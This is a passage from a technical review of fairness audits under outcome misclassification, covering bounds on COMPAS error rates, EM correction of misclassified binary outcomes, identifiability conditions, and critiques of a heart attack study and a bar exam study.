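They consider it unlikely that a tool would flag hidden recidivists more often than the reoffenders whom the police catch. This seems right for a score that depends on a person's criminal record, because someone who is good at avoiding arrest will tend to have a short one. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues point out that a person's criminal record may depend on where they live as well as on what they do, so living in a lightly policed area could have the same effect. If the tool does flag hidden recidivists less often, the gap in false negative rates is wider than it looked. The gap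 in false positive rates is wider too, unless the tool flags hidden recidivists even less often than it flags everyone without a new arrest.

The extremes are possible in principle. Suppose a tool uses a single yes-or-no characteristic. Everyone with the characteristic reoffends, and the police catch 60% of them. Fewer than half of the others reoffend, and the police catch all who do. A tool that flags anyone whose chance of arrest exceeds 50% would then flag every hidden recidivist. The paper calls this example contrived. In its more realistic simulations, the chance of escaping arrest rises or falls smoothly with risk, and hidden recidivists have both high and low scores, which suggests that the bounds are usually too wide. Under conditional independence, the tool would flag 52.3% of the hidden recidivists, the same share as for white defendants with a new arrest. At α = 0.12, the ranges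 for white defendants then shrink to a false positive rate of 16.3%, a false negative rate of 47.7% and a predictive value of 77%, the same values that the correction formula gives for an arrest rate of 77%.

The same bounds apply to any classifier. In a further experiment on the COMPAS data, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova compared four classifiers that each flagged about 30% of defendants. Two were COMPAS with a higher cut-off and an ordinary logistic regression, and no pattern of hidden recidivism with α up to 0.2 could equalise their error rates across race. The other two were designed to equalise the false negative rate. Their error rates could be equal once α exceeded 0.08, and at α = 0.12 one of them came close to parity if it flagged a third of the hidden recidivists. This is more encouraging than the experiment by Wang, Liu and Levy, in which enforcing parity on inaccurate labels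 harmed the group whose labels were accurate. However, it shows only that parity is possible, because auditors cannot observe what share of the hidden recidivists a classifier flagged.

Label errors can also harm a tool during training. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) changes a growing share of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative and trains models on the result. The models' sensitivity for that group fell sharply, and the label errors affected fairness considerably more than having too few members of the group in the data did. Even when the label errors were weak, leaving the group out of the training data was better than including it.

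### Overall accuracy and calibration

In its reply to ProPublica, Northpointe also relied on the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting as half. A score no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5. To calculate it, an analyst ranks everyone by score. If n₁ people have the outcome, n₀ do not, and R is the sum of the ranks of those who do, then

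AUC = [R − n₁(n₁ + 1)/2] / (n₁ × n₀).

With k hidden recidivists, n₁ grows by k, n₀ shrinks by k, and R grows by the sum of the hidden recidivists' ranks. The lower bound comes from assuming that they had the lowest scores among people with no new arrest, and the upper bound from assuming that they had the highest. COMPAS has an AUC of about 0.69 for both Black and white defendants when rearrest is the outcome. For white defendants, the bounds are 0.63 and 0.76 at α = 0.05, and 0.51 and 0.84 at α = 0.12. At α = 0.12, the score could be almost useless for white defendants, or much better for them than for Black defendants.

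Calibration was more sensitive to misclassification. A common test is a logistic regression of rearrest on score and race. If the coefficient on race is not statistically significant, analysts conclude that a given score corresponds to the same risk of rearrest in both groups. COMPAS passes this test for rearrest. For reoffending, it could fail at α = 0.04 if the hidden recidivists had certain scores, and it would fail at α = 0.07 whatever their scores were. In both cases, white defendants would reoffend more often than Black defendants with the same score, so the score would be biased against Black defendants.

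A second test compares the two groups' rearrest rates at each of the ten COMPAS score levels and combines the differences into a chi-squared statistic. COMPAS passes this test, with a p-value of 0.49. But it would fail if there were 20 hidden recidivists, less than 1% of the white defendants, and all were white defendants with a score of 8, where the racial difference in rearrest was already largest. When Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova limited hidden recidivists to roughly a tenth of the reoffenders at any score level, it took 30 of them, at scores 6, 7 and 8, to make the test fail. An algorithm chose these positions to change the result as much as possible, and 20 hidden recidivists scattered at random would hardly affect it. Even so, passing the test for rearrest is very weak evidence that the score is calibrated for reoffending.

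The calibration results also depend heavily on the assumption that all hidden recidivists are white. A score that is calibrated for rearrest is also calibrated for reoffending if the police miss the same fraction of reoffenders in both groups at every score value, however large that fraction is, but not if the fraction differs between the groups.

### The Pennsylvania data

Hidden recidivism can also explain away an apparent bias. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing had reported that its own risk tool seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova did not have the tool, so they built a similar one from the Commission's records of people sentenced between 2004 and 2006, and tested it on 55,031 offenders whom they had held out. It had the same problem: white offenders were rearrested less often than Black offenders with the same score. (One passage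 of the paper says that the tool underestimates white offenders' risk, but only overestimation fits its results.)

Unlike COMPAS, this tool clearly fails the chi-squared test. Of the 31,607 white offenders, 13,552 had a new arrest. The tool would pass with as few as 1,001 hidden recidivists among the rest, or 6.9% of all white reoffenders. In this solution, 879 of the hidden recidivists have scores in the top half of the scale, where the miscalibration was worst. The regression test gives a similar result, with calibration possible for α from 0.03 to about 0.13. Above that range, the tool might underestimate the risk of white offenders.

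This matters because the obvious remedy for the apparent bias is to lower white offenders' scores, which would increase the racial difference in scores. There is no bias to correct if the police miss slightly more white reoffenders than Black ones, but the bias against white offenders is larger than it appears if they miss more Black reoffenders.

### What the analysis assumes

The method mainly assumes perfect specificity, meaning that the police never arrest anyone who has not reoffended. It also assumes perfect sensitivity, meaning that the police catch every reoffender, but only for the Black group and only in the main text. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova call both assumptions implausible and say that they made them to simplify the presentation. The method varies the misclassification rate α instead of treating it as known. Later papers describe these assumptions inconsistently. Hochstedler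 Webb and colleagues write that the method relies on "known misclassification rates and perfect sensitivity assumptions". Methods that estimate the rates from the data are a separate approach, which Hochstedler Webb and Wells (2023), in *Statistical inference for association studies in the presence of binary outcome misclassification*, apply to a single proxy.

Hochstedler Webb and colleagues also cite the COMPAS reanalysis as evidence that 4% to 7% misclassification can produce significant bias against Black defendants. The 4% and 7% are the two values of α from the regression test. They correspond to the police missing about 9% and 15% of white reoffenders, rates that seem less negligible.

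The supplement to the 2020 paper drops the assumption of perfect sensitivity by giving each group its own α. The same formulas still apply, because the bounds for one group do not depend on the other group's records. According to the paper, the simplifying assumption does not change its results qualitatively, but some of them do change. Suppose that 12% of each group are hidden recidivists. The false positive rate could then be as high as 29.2% for white defendants and as low as 26.7% for Black defendants, so parity in false positive rates becomes possible. However, the tool would have to follow an odd pattern, flagging almost all of the Black hidden recidivists and almost none of the white ones, and the gap in false negative rates would then be very large. Parity in false negative rates also becomes possible, but it requires nearly the opposite pattern, so the groups still cannot have parity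 in both rates at once.

The bounds above would need to be extended to account for false arrests. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues cite evidence that wrongful arrests may be a considerable share of arrests even for the most serious offences, and they cannot identify such cases in their own data. If some people with a new arrest did not reoffend, the records contain errors in both directions, and the bounds no longer cover every possibility.

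### Which values of α are defensible

An auditor who uses these bounds has to say how many reoffenders the police plausibly miss in each group. The COMPAS reanalysis focuses on the case where police miss more white reoffenders. This fits drug offences, for which surveys find similar rates of offending across racial groups but arrest records show a large difference. For violent offences, the evidence weakly suggests the opposite, because the police records that Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues studied show higher arrest rates for white offenders.

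In *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records*, Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2023) adjusted police records for unreported crimes using a national survey that asks people whether they have been victims of crime and whether the police found out. They used 11,145 incidents from the survey to model how the chance of a report depends on the type of crime, the injuries, the people involved and other details. They applied the model to police records from 2006 to 2015. If the model gives incidents of a certain kind a 25% chance of reaching the police, each recorded incident of that kind stands for four.

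| | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Violent offences that reach the police | 44% | 48% |
| Reported offences that lead to arrest | 49% | 37% |
| All violent offences that lead to arrest | 21% | 17% |
| Robbery | 17% | 9% |
| Aggravated assault | 34% | 25% |
| Simple assault | 22% | 18% |
| Sex offences | 5% | 5% |

The last four rows also count unreported offences. After the researchers accounted for the circumstances of each crime, the racial difference in arrests was close to zero except for robbery, where white offenders were still more likely to be arrested. They regard the arrest rates as upper limits, partly because the police may not record every crime they hear about.

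These percentages are rates per crime, whereas α counts people, so subtracting them from 100 doesn't show how many reoffenders the police miss. A person who commits several offences has several chances of arrest. If each offence independently carries a 21% chance, someone who commits three has a 51% chance of at least one arrest, and someone who commits five has a 69% chance. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues cite research in which most offenders commit a few crimes a year, while a small group commits more than 100 and has a low chance of arrest for each. The police data have no identifiers for offenders, so they don't show how many crimes each person committed.

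If there are no false arrests, the COMPAS data limit how many reoffenders the police could have missed. Since 39% of white defendants have a new arrest and there cannot be more reoffenders than defendants, the police must have caught at least 39% of the white reoffenders. α could still be far above 0.12. If the police caught half of the white reoffenders, α would be 0.39 and the false positive rate could be anything from 0% to 67%. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova tried to estimate the missed share from the COMPAS data. One estimator put it at 12% to 18% for white defendants and another at about 55%. The researchers attribute such results to poor predictive models and assumptions that probably do not hold.

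Studies that ask offenders about their own crimes are closer to what an auditor needs, because they can measure arrests per person. Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues mention three such analyses, one of jail inmates in the 1970s and two of serious juvenile offenders, none of which found a racial disparity in arrests. These populations may not resemble the defendants in Broward County. The police records have a similar weakness, because the 16 states in the 2021 study include neither Florida nor Pennsylvania. Even for a state in the study, a statewide figure could be quite wrong for a tool used in one county. In Tennessee, the racial gap in arrest rates for simple assault was 20 percentage points across the state but averaged 4 points within its core cities.

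The choice between these sources changes the conclusion about COMPAS. The recorded gap in false positive rates is 21 percentage points. Suppose the tool is equally likely to flag the reoffenders whom the police catch and those they miss. The gap then grows to 28.5 points if 12% of white defendants and no Black defendants are hidden recidivists. It shrinks to 12.5 points if 12% of Black defendants and no white defendants are, and to 19.6 points if 12% of each group are. An audit of rearrest for drug offences could reasonably give more weight to the first scenario, while an audit for violent offences should consider at least the second and third. COMPAS counts new arrests for many kinds of offence, and there is no good evidence on which scenario fits that mixture. A careful audit would therefore vary α separately for each group and report which combinations reverse its conclusion.

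### Bounds from causal graphs

Deriving bounds by hand becomes tedious when the assumptions change or the data have several defects. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Fishman and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for computing the bounds automatically. The method is for auditors who can see each person's group, recorded outcome and prediction, but not the other characteristics used to make the prediction.

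The auditor first draws a causal graph, in which arrows show which variables may influence which others. For a faulty proxy, the graph contains the group, the true outcome, the proxy, the tool's prediction and an unobserved variable that stands for everything else. The auditor then limits how often the proxy can be wrong, for example to at most 5% of people, and adds any further assumptions, such as that there are no false arrests. Because every observed variable has only a few possible values, each can respond to the others in only finitely many ways. The frequencies of these response patterns are unknown. A solver searches for the mixtures of patterns that fit the data and give the smallest and largest values of the fairness measure. If it has to stop early, the bounds are wider than necessary but still valid.

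Fawkes and colleagues checked the method by reproducing the COMPAS bounds, though they describe the outcome as a new conviction when it was a new arrest. They then changed the assumptions. When they removed the arrow from personal characteristics to the proxy, so that the police were equally likely to miss any reoffender within a group, the false negative rate no longer varied with α and equalled the recorded one. The other two ranges became much narrower. This is the conditional independence assumption again, and the false positive rate becomes

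FPR = [p₀₁ − α × p₁₁/(p₁₀ + p₁₁)] / (p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α).

(The paper's appendix prints p₁₀ in place of p₁₁ in the numerator.) If all the errors are instead false arrests, the same independence assumption fixes the false positive rate and leaves the false negative rate uncertain. Fawkes and colleagues warn that narrow bounds based on an unrealistic assumption can give a false sense of security. They recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible, so the auditor can see how much of the conclusion depends on each one.

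They also applied the method to two other defects. One is selection, where some people are missing from the data. The other is what they call "extra-classificatory policy", where the organisation using the tool influences the outcome in some other way. For example, a bank that charges some borrowers higher interest makes them more likely to default. These defects are common in datasets used to test fairness methods. Of the 12 datasets in the paper's appendix that correspond to a real decision, the authors judged that 9 use a proxy for the outcome and 11 have a selection problem.

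For their main experiment, they trained 18 classifiers on each of 14 standard datasets, one for each combination of three model types and six fairness criteria. They then calculated how far each classifier could violate the criterion it was trained to meet if the data had small defects. Even small defects often made the original result uninformative. In a separate test on census income data, a classifier trained for equalized odds could have had the largest possible violation if up to 5% of labels were wrong and up to 5% of people were missing.

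Statistical parity was the most robust criterion, which is partly true by definition because it does not use the outcome. Predictive parity was generally the most fragile, and the COMPAS bounds help to explain why. Flagged hidden recidivists raise the predictive value by α₁ divided by the share of people flagged, so a small α₁ can change the predictive value greatly when a tool flags few people. The ranking varied between datasets, and in several datasets on credit, promotion and education, the false negative rate and the predictive value of a negative result were the most fragile.

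These figures are all worst cases and don't measure how likely the worst case is. Experiments with known label errors suggest that the actual distortion varies a lot. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, the image study in the background section, found a large discrepancy for faces, but on another dataset measured and true performance differed by only 2.4 percentage points at the highest level of corruption. An audit that is fragile in Fawkes and colleagues' sense has therefore not established its conclusion, though the conclusion may still be correct.

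More recent work applies bounds to other problems. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) place bounds on measures of whether a person's score would have been different if their race, age or sex had been different, and apply the method to COMPAS. These bounds account for unknown causal relationships, not for errors in the arrest records. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives sharp bounds on the best available trade-offs between fairness and accuracy under selective labels.

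## Estimating misclassification from a single proxy without true labels

The bounds depend on a level of misclassification that the auditor has to assume. Some regression methods instead estimate the proxy's sensitivity and specificity from the proxy itself, without gold-standard labels. To audit a risk score, an auditor could put these estimates into the correction formula. If the proxy is the decision being audited, such as an exam result, the estimates are the audit's findings.

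### One number and three unknowns

A single yes-or-no proxy supplies one number for each group, the share of people with a recorded "yes":

p* = Se × p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p).

Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence are all unknown, so countless combinations fit, as with the 24% arrest rate in group B of the earlier example.

Regression methods use personal characteristics to get more equations. Suppose sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) are the same for everyone in a group, and the chance of the true outcome rises with some risk factor x. When x is very low, almost nobody has the outcome, so nearly every recorded "yes" is false, and the share of people with a recorded "yes" is about 1 − Sp. When x is very high, almost everyone has the outcome, and that share is about Se. The two error rates can therefore be estimated from the floor and ceiling at which the recorded rate levels off.

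Few datasets reach both extremes, so analysts assume a particular curve, usually logistic, and extrapolate. The table below compares two explanations of the same records. In one, the probability of the true outcome is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and the records have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. In the other, the records contain no errors, and the probability of the true outcome follows a flatter logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^(0.206 − 0.68x)).

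| Share with a recorded "yes" | x = −4 | x = −1 | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record with errors | 11.3% | 28.8% | 45.0% | 61.2% | 78.7% |
| Record without errors | 5.1% | 29.2% | 44.9% | 61.6% | 92.5% |

Between x = −1 and x = 1, the two rows differ by at most half a percentage point. If everyone in the data fell in that range, an auditor would need roughly half a million people to tell the two explanations apart reliably, even though under one of them the record misses a fifth of all cases. The auditor would need far fewer people if the data included people at x = −4 and x = 4, but the comparison would work only if the true curve is logistic. A record without errors would produce exactly the first row if the true outcome rate levelled off at 10% and 80%.

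### A regression model with three parts

Hochstedler Webb and Wells extended this approach to errors that depend on personal characteristics. Their model consists of three logistic regressions. X stands for the characteristics that predict the true outcome, and Z for those that predict errors in the record. In a fairness audit, Z would include race or sex. The logit of a probability q is the logarithm of its odds, log[q/(1 − q)].

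True outcome: logit p(X) = β₀ + β₁X

Sensitivity: logit Se(Z) = a₀ + a₁Z

False positive rate: logit [1 − Sp(Z)] = b₀ + b₁Z

The probability that person i has a recorded "yes" is then

qᵢ = Se(Zᵢ) × p(Xᵢ) + [1 − Sp(Zᵢ)] × [1 − p(Xᵢ)],

and the log-likelihood, which measures how well a set of coefficients explains the records, is

ℓ = Σ [Y*ᵢ log qᵢ + (1 − Y*ᵢ) log(1 − qᵢ)].

The true outcome does not appear in the log-likelihood, so an analyst can look for the coefficients that maximise it with nothing but the records. A general-purpose optimiser can do this, but Hochstedler Webb and Wells found that with more than a few characteristics the result depended heavily on the starting values. They mostly rely on the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which treats the true outcome as missing data:

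1. Choose starting values. The coefficients for the true outcome can come from a naive regression, and the error rates can start at any plausible level.
2. For each person, calculate w, the probability that the true outcome is "yes" given the record. This is Se × p / q for someone with a recorded "yes" and (1 − Se) × p / (1 − q) for someone with a recorded "no".
3. Update the true-outcome coefficients with a logistic regression of w on X.
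4. Update the sensitivity coefficients with a logistic regression of the record on Z, giving each person the weight w. Update the false positive coefficients in the same way with the weight 1 − w.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the log-likelihood stops improving.

For example, if p is 0.3, Se is 0.8 and Sp is 0.9, then q is 0.31. A person with a recorded "yes" has a 77% probability of having the outcome (0.24/0.31), and a person with a recorded "no" has a 9% probability (0.06/0.69). In step 4, each recorded "yes" counts as 0.77 of a true positive and 0.23 of a false positive.

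The algorithm does not add information. Without any characteristics in X or Z, step 4 would turn these weights back into the starting sensitivity of 0.8 and specificity of 0.9, and the algorithm would stop there. It would likewise return any other starting values that gave 31%.

The R package COMBO implements the method. According to its manual, *Correcting Misclassified Binary Outcomes in Association Studies* (Hochstedler Webb, 2024), the algorithm stops when a round changes the log-likelihood by less than 0.0000001, or after 1,500 rounds. The package also prints the results of three simpler models, which assume perfect specificity, perfect sensitivity or no errors. It can fit a two-stage version of the method for two successive proxies.

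### Label switching

Even with good predictors, the model always has two best solutions. A record with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in a group with 30% prevalence gives 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 31% recorded positives. A record with 10% sensitivity and 20% specificity in a group with 70% prevalence also gives 31%, from 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3, because the second solution swaps the labels of the people with and without the outcome.

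Exchanging the two latent classes in the regression model reverses the sign of every β and swaps the sensitivity and false positive equations. The new sensitivity is one minus the old specificity, the new specificity is one minus the old sensitivity, and Youden's J changes sign, here from 0.7 to −0.7. The log-likelihood stays the same, so the algorithm may converge to either solution.

Hochstedler Webb and Wells calculate J for both solutions and keep the one with the higher value. This assumes that the record is, on average, better than chance. Their Bayesian version of the model samples possible coefficients using several random sequences, or chains. Chains can settle on different solutions, and averaging across them would give meaningless results, so the correction has to be applied to each chain before combining them.

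The assumption is reasonable for most records, but it cannot be tested from the data. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) makes the same point about repeated judgments from a language model, where a grader that is worse than chance cannot be distinguished from a better one with the labels swapped. The paper's model for data with some true labels does not need the assumption.

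The J in this correction is an average over the whole sample, which creates a further difficulty for a fairness audit. Suppose group A makes up 80% of the sample and has a J of 0.7, while group B has a sensitivity and a specificity of 40% each, which gives a J of −0.2. The average is 0.52, so the correction keeps this solution even though the record is worse than chance for group B. The labels cannot be exchanged for group B alone, because "yes" would then mean different things in the two groups. A negative J could mean either that the record really is worse than chance or that the model's estimates are wrong, so an auditor should calculate J for every group.

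### When the solution is unique

Choosing between two relabelled solutions helps only if there are no others. Duan, Ning and colleagues (2021), in *On the global identifiability of logistic regression models with misclassified outcomes*, proved exactly when this is true for a model in which sensitivity and specificity are the same for everyone. They assume that Se + Sp exceeds 1 and that every combination of the characteristics' values can occur. The solution is then unique if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

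- One characteristic predicts the true outcome and takes at least four values.
- Two characteristics predict the true outcome, and at least one of them takes three or more values.
- Three characteristics predict the true outcome.

With one characteristic, x, the model has four unknowns: Se, Sp, β₀ and β₁. Each value of x supplies one recorded rate. If x takes only three values, the analyst can pick any specificity within some range and find values of the other three unknowns that reproduce the three rates exactly. Duan and colleagues show that as the specificity increases across this range, the predicted rate at a fourth value of x moves in only one direction, so only one specificity can match the recorded rate there. If x does not predict the outcome, the recorded rate is the same at every value of x, and the analyst has only one equation.

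A model can have as many equations as unknowns and still have more than one solution. Duan and colleagues cite one such case, an analysis of two correlated diagnostic tests in three populations, where many solutions fit. They write that their own result "relies critically on the parametric assumptions" and leave differential misclassification to future work.

A fairness audit is meant to detect differential misclassification. Hochstedler Webb and Wells acknowledge that the theorem assumes constant error rates, but argue that it extends to their model. They reason that the theorem covers the overall sensitivity and specificity, so the coefficients on Z require only the usual logistic regression condition that no characteristic in Z is an exact combination of the others.

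That argument has a gap, so it isn't a proof. The usual requirement for logistic regression guarantees unique coefficients when the analyst knows which people the regression applies to. The sensitivity regression applies only to people who truly have the outcome, and the analyst can't identify them. If the recorded rate changes with age, the change could come from the true outcome, the sensitivity or the specificity, and the theorem does not show that the data can separate the three.

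The theorem does cover the important case where Z contains only race. The error rates are then constant within each racial group, and the theorem applies to each group separately as long as other characteristics predict the outcome well enough to meet its conditions. This remains true if race is also in X and J is positive in every group. The theorem does not apply if Z contains a continuous characteristic such as age.

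### Which variables affect only the outcome or only the errors

If there are no false positives, the recorded rate is p(X) × Se(Z), the true rate times the probability that a true case is recorded. When X and Z contain the same characteristics, the two logistic curves can be swapped without changing their product. For example, a neighbourhood where 40% of people offend and the police catch 60% of them has the same recorded rate, 24%, as one where 60% offend and the police catch 40%. If neighbourhood might affect both offending and policing, we cannot separate the two effects using the records alone.

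An exclusion restriction, which assumes that some variable affects either the true outcome or the errors but not both, can single out one solution. Hochstedler Webb and Wells cite earlier work showing that a model with one-sided errors has a unique solution if a continuous variable appears in only one of the two equations.

Exclusion restrictions matter more when the analyst does not assume a logistic curve. Lewbel (2000), in *Identification of the Binary Choice Model with Misclassification*, proved that the data can determine a binary regression without a known curve, even when error rates depend on the characteristics in unknown ways. But if every variable might affect both the outcome and the errors in any way, a record with no errors and an unusual outcome curve will always fit the data.

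Putting race in Z but not in X is also an exclusion restriction. It assumes that people of different races who are alike in X have the same chance of the true outcome. The model must then attribute any remaining racial difference in the records to misclassification, which comes close to assuming the audit's result. An analyst could avoid this by putting race in both equations, but then only the shape of the logistic curve would separate a difference in outcomes from a difference in errors.

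### One-sided errors and weak identification

An earlier method by Lauren Beesley and Bhramar Mukherjee (2020) assumes perfect specificity, so the record can miss cases but never contains false ones. Because errors run in only one direction, label switching does not arise. Sensitivity may vary with personal characteristics, and the method can also adjust for a sample that does not represent the population. *Using SAMBA* (Beesley 2020) describes software for the method.

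Perfect specificity is a strong assumption for arrests or diagnoses, but researchers can sometimes make it true by design. *Estimating Program Participation with Partial Validation* (2025) considers surveys in which researchers can verify one of the two possible answers. Correcting the errors in that answer turns two-sided misclassification into one-sided. Similarly, an auditor who could check and correct every recorded "yes" would be left with only false negatives.

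Estimation can be difficult even when errors are one-sided. In *Bayesian inference for unidirectional misclassification of a binary response trait* (2018), Xia and Gustafson proved that the main coefficients of a model with one-sided errors have a unique solution unless the only characteristic is a single yes-or-no variable. They also found that a logistic model with quantitative characteristics can be weakly identified, meaning that very different coefficients fit almost equally well, as with the two curves at the start of this section. Some coefficients can then be hard to estimate even from quite large samples, and for such cases they recommend using the model as a sensitivity analysis. Beesley and Mukherjee handled similar numerical problems by fixing some parameters at known values.

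Hochstedler Webb and Wells tested their own method on simulated data. In one setting with 10,000 people, the record had an average sensitivity of 92% and an average specificity of 94%. The true coefficient on X was −2, but a naive regression gave −1.36 on average, while the EM algorithm gave −2.01. In a harder setting with 1,000 people and more errors, the EM estimate was off by 5%, compared with 20% for the method that assumes perfect specificity.

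These simulations show that the algorithm works when its model is correct. The true outcome followed a logistic curve in X, and the variable that drove the errors had no direct effect on the outcome. *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models* offers a harder test because it compares survey answers with linked administrative records. Methods that assumed errors were unrelated to personal characteristics were sensitive to the choice of curve, and they increased the bias in every case examined where that assumption was false. Methods that let errors depend on characteristics did well when researchers had validation data or an accurate model of the misreporting. An auditor with one proxy and no true labels has no validation data and little means of checking such a model.

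Pires and Quinino (2019), in *Repeated responses in misclassification binary regression*, warn that existing methods can lead to serious inference errors and propose measuring the outcome more than once.

### The heart attack study

Hochstedler Webb and Wells applied their model to the 2020 Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a US health care survey. Of 12,731 people aged 18 to 85, 640 (5%) reported having had a heart attack. Doctors misdiagnose heart attacks more often in women and younger patients, so some of these answers could be wrong. The true-outcome equation contained age, smoking and exercise, and the error equations contained sex and age.

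The correction raised the estimated odds ratio of a heart attack for smokers from 1.9 in the naive regression to 4.7 in the EM estimates. The study reports a sensitivity of 76.3% and a specificity of 94.4% for men, compared with 59.1% and 97.1% for women. In a summary for general readers, Hochstedler Webb and Wells write that doctors may miss as many as 40% of heart attacks in women.

These figures don't fit together. The study puts the true prevalence at 5%. With a sensitivity of 76.3% and a specificity of 94.4%, about 9% of men would report a heart attack, and the corresponding figure for women would be about 6%, but only 5% of the sample did. The discrepancy arises because the study averages sensitivity over everyone in the sample, including the large majority who never had a heart attack. The share of heart attacks that people report should give more weight to those likely to have had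 one:

Sensitivity = Σ p(Xᵢ) Se(Zᵢ) / Σ p(Xᵢ).

The difference matters here because heart attacks are most common among older people, and the estimated sensitivity falls steeply with age. The table below uses the published EM coefficients. The paper describes age as centred and scaled, but the coefficients reproduce the reported averages only if age is in years.

| Probability of reporting a heart attack | Average age | 10 years older | 25 years older |
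|---|---|---|---|
| Men who had one | 95% | 73% | 12% |
| Men who did not | 3% | 6% | 19% |
| Women who had one | 77% | 32% | 2% |
| Women who did not | 1% | 3% | 9% |

In the fitted model, among people 25 years older than average, those who never had a heart attack are more likely to report one than those who did. J is negative for these people but positive on average, so the label-switching correction does not detect the problem. It is very hard to believe that only 2% of older women who have had a heart attack report it. More likely, the model could not separate the effect of age on heart attacks from its effect on reporting. Age is the only continuous characteristic in the model, and it appears in all three equations. At any one age, each sex has four recorded rates, one for each combination of smoking and exercise, which is too few to meet the conditions of Duan and colleagues.

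The result for women also depends on leaving sex out of the true-outcome equation, which assumes that men and women of the same age, with the same smoking and exercise habits, are equally likely to have had a heart attack. But men have more heart attacks than women of the same age. The model can only attribute the resulting gap in reports to a difference in accuracy, so it estimates that women are less likely than men to report a heart attack whether or not they had one, even though a true difference in heart attacks would produce the same pattern.

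The study's two estimation methods give conflicting estimates of the sex difference in sensitivity. On the logit scale, the coefficient for women is −1.77 with the EM algorithm, a very large difference, and −0.14 with the Bayesian version (standard error 0.32), which is compatible with no difference. Hochstedler Webb and Wells prefer the EM result because EM was more accurate in most of their simulations. However, the EM standard error of 0.036 is far too small. If 5% of the sample, about 640 people, had a heart attack, the standard error could not be below about 0.16 even if we knew exactly who they were. Women's and men's heart attacks may well be missed at different rates, as other studies suggest, but this analysis provides little evidence of the size of the difference.

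### The bar exam study

Hochstedler Webb and Wells (2025), in *COMBO and COMMA*, used the same model to examine whether the American bar exam, which law graduates must pass to practise, treats Black and white candidates differently. The data come from a national study that the Law School Admission Council published in 1998. The proxy is whether the candidate passed. The true outcome is whether the candidate "should have been" admitted to the bar, which in the model depends on law school grades and the score on the law school admission test (LSAT). Race appears only in the error equations.

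| | White students | Black students |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (EM) | 100% | 99.7% |
| Specificity (EM) | 47.5% | 56.2% |
| Specificity (Bayesian) | 37.3% | 49.2% |

On these estimates, nearly everyone who should pass does. Among students who should not pass, 52.5% of white students and 43.8% of Black students pass anyway. Hochstedler Webb and Wells conclude that white students are more likely to pass when they should not.

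Unlike the heart attack model, this one meets the conditions for a unique solution, because the error rates vary only by race and the two scores take many values. The racial difference in specificity is still uncertain, since the coefficient for race is −0.35 with a standard error of 0.26, giving a 95% interval of −0.86 to 0.16. The comparison model, which fixes sensitivity at 100%, gives almost the same coefficient with a standard error of 0.09, which would make the difference statistically significant. It is unclear why fixing sensitivity adds so much precision, since the full model already estimates it at almost 100%.

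The larger problem is that the data contain no measure of how competent these students were as lawyers, so the model alone defines who "should have been admitted". It assumes that the probability of the true outcome follows a logistic curve in test scores and grades, and uses the curve that best explains the exam results. A logistic curve approaches zero for the weakest students, so if about half of them pass, the model counts their passes as errors. But the exam could be measuring competence correctly if many students with poor scores and grades prepare well for it or pass on a later attempt. The pass rate would then level off because the true rate of competence does, and the specificity could be 100%.

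The comparison by race has the same weakness. Leaving race out of the true-outcome equation means assuming that Black and white students with the same scores and grades are equally likely to deserve admission. Any racial gap in pass rates among such students is then counted as exam error. But if law schools or the LSAT measure the two groups differently, some of the gap could reflect a real difference in preparation.

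The model could also hide a more serious unfairness. Suppose the LSAT understates Black students' ability, so that among students with the same low scores, a larger share of Black students than white students deserve to pass. If these Black students pass at a lower rate, the exam is failing qualified Black candidates, which is a problem of sensitivity. But because students with high scores nearly always pass, the model could still estimate a sensitivity near 100% for both groups and attribute the gap to unqualified white students who passed.

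## Identifying error rates from several proxies

An auditor with a single proxy has to assume the shape of a curve to separate the true outcome from errors in the record. More proxies can make that assumption unnecessary, because accurate records of the same event tend to agree. Suppose an auditor has arrest records and a survey in which the same people report their own offences. If people with an arrest report offences more often than people without one, the two proxies are associated. Under conditional independence, only the true outcome can explain that association, so its strength is evidence of how accurate the proxies are.

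### Two proxies and two populations

Two yes-or-no proxies divide a group into four cells. The four shares add up to 100%, so the data supply three free numbers. There are five unknowns: the prevalence, and a sensitivity and specificity for each proxy. The covariance measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

C₁₂ = P(both "yes") − P(first "yes") × P(second "yes").

Under conditional independence, this equals

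C₁₂ = p(1 − p) × J₁ × J₂,

where J₁ and J₂ are the proxies' values of Youden's J. Weak agreement could therefore mean that either proxy is poor, or that nearly everyone has the same true outcome.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that adding a second population can make the error rates of two tests identifiable. They assumed that the populations have different prevalences but that each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both. The data then supply six numbers for six unknowns: four error rates and two prevalences.

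Hui and Walter's example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, in 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated prevalences of 2.7% and 71.7%, and miss rates of 3.4% for the Mantoux test and 3.1% for the Tine. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by a laboratory culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. This good agreement is a little surprising, because Hui and Walter thought conditional independence reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, and two skin tests hardly fit that description. The check provides little evidence about whether the tests were equally sensitive in both populations, because only about 15 people in the school sample were estimated to have the disease.

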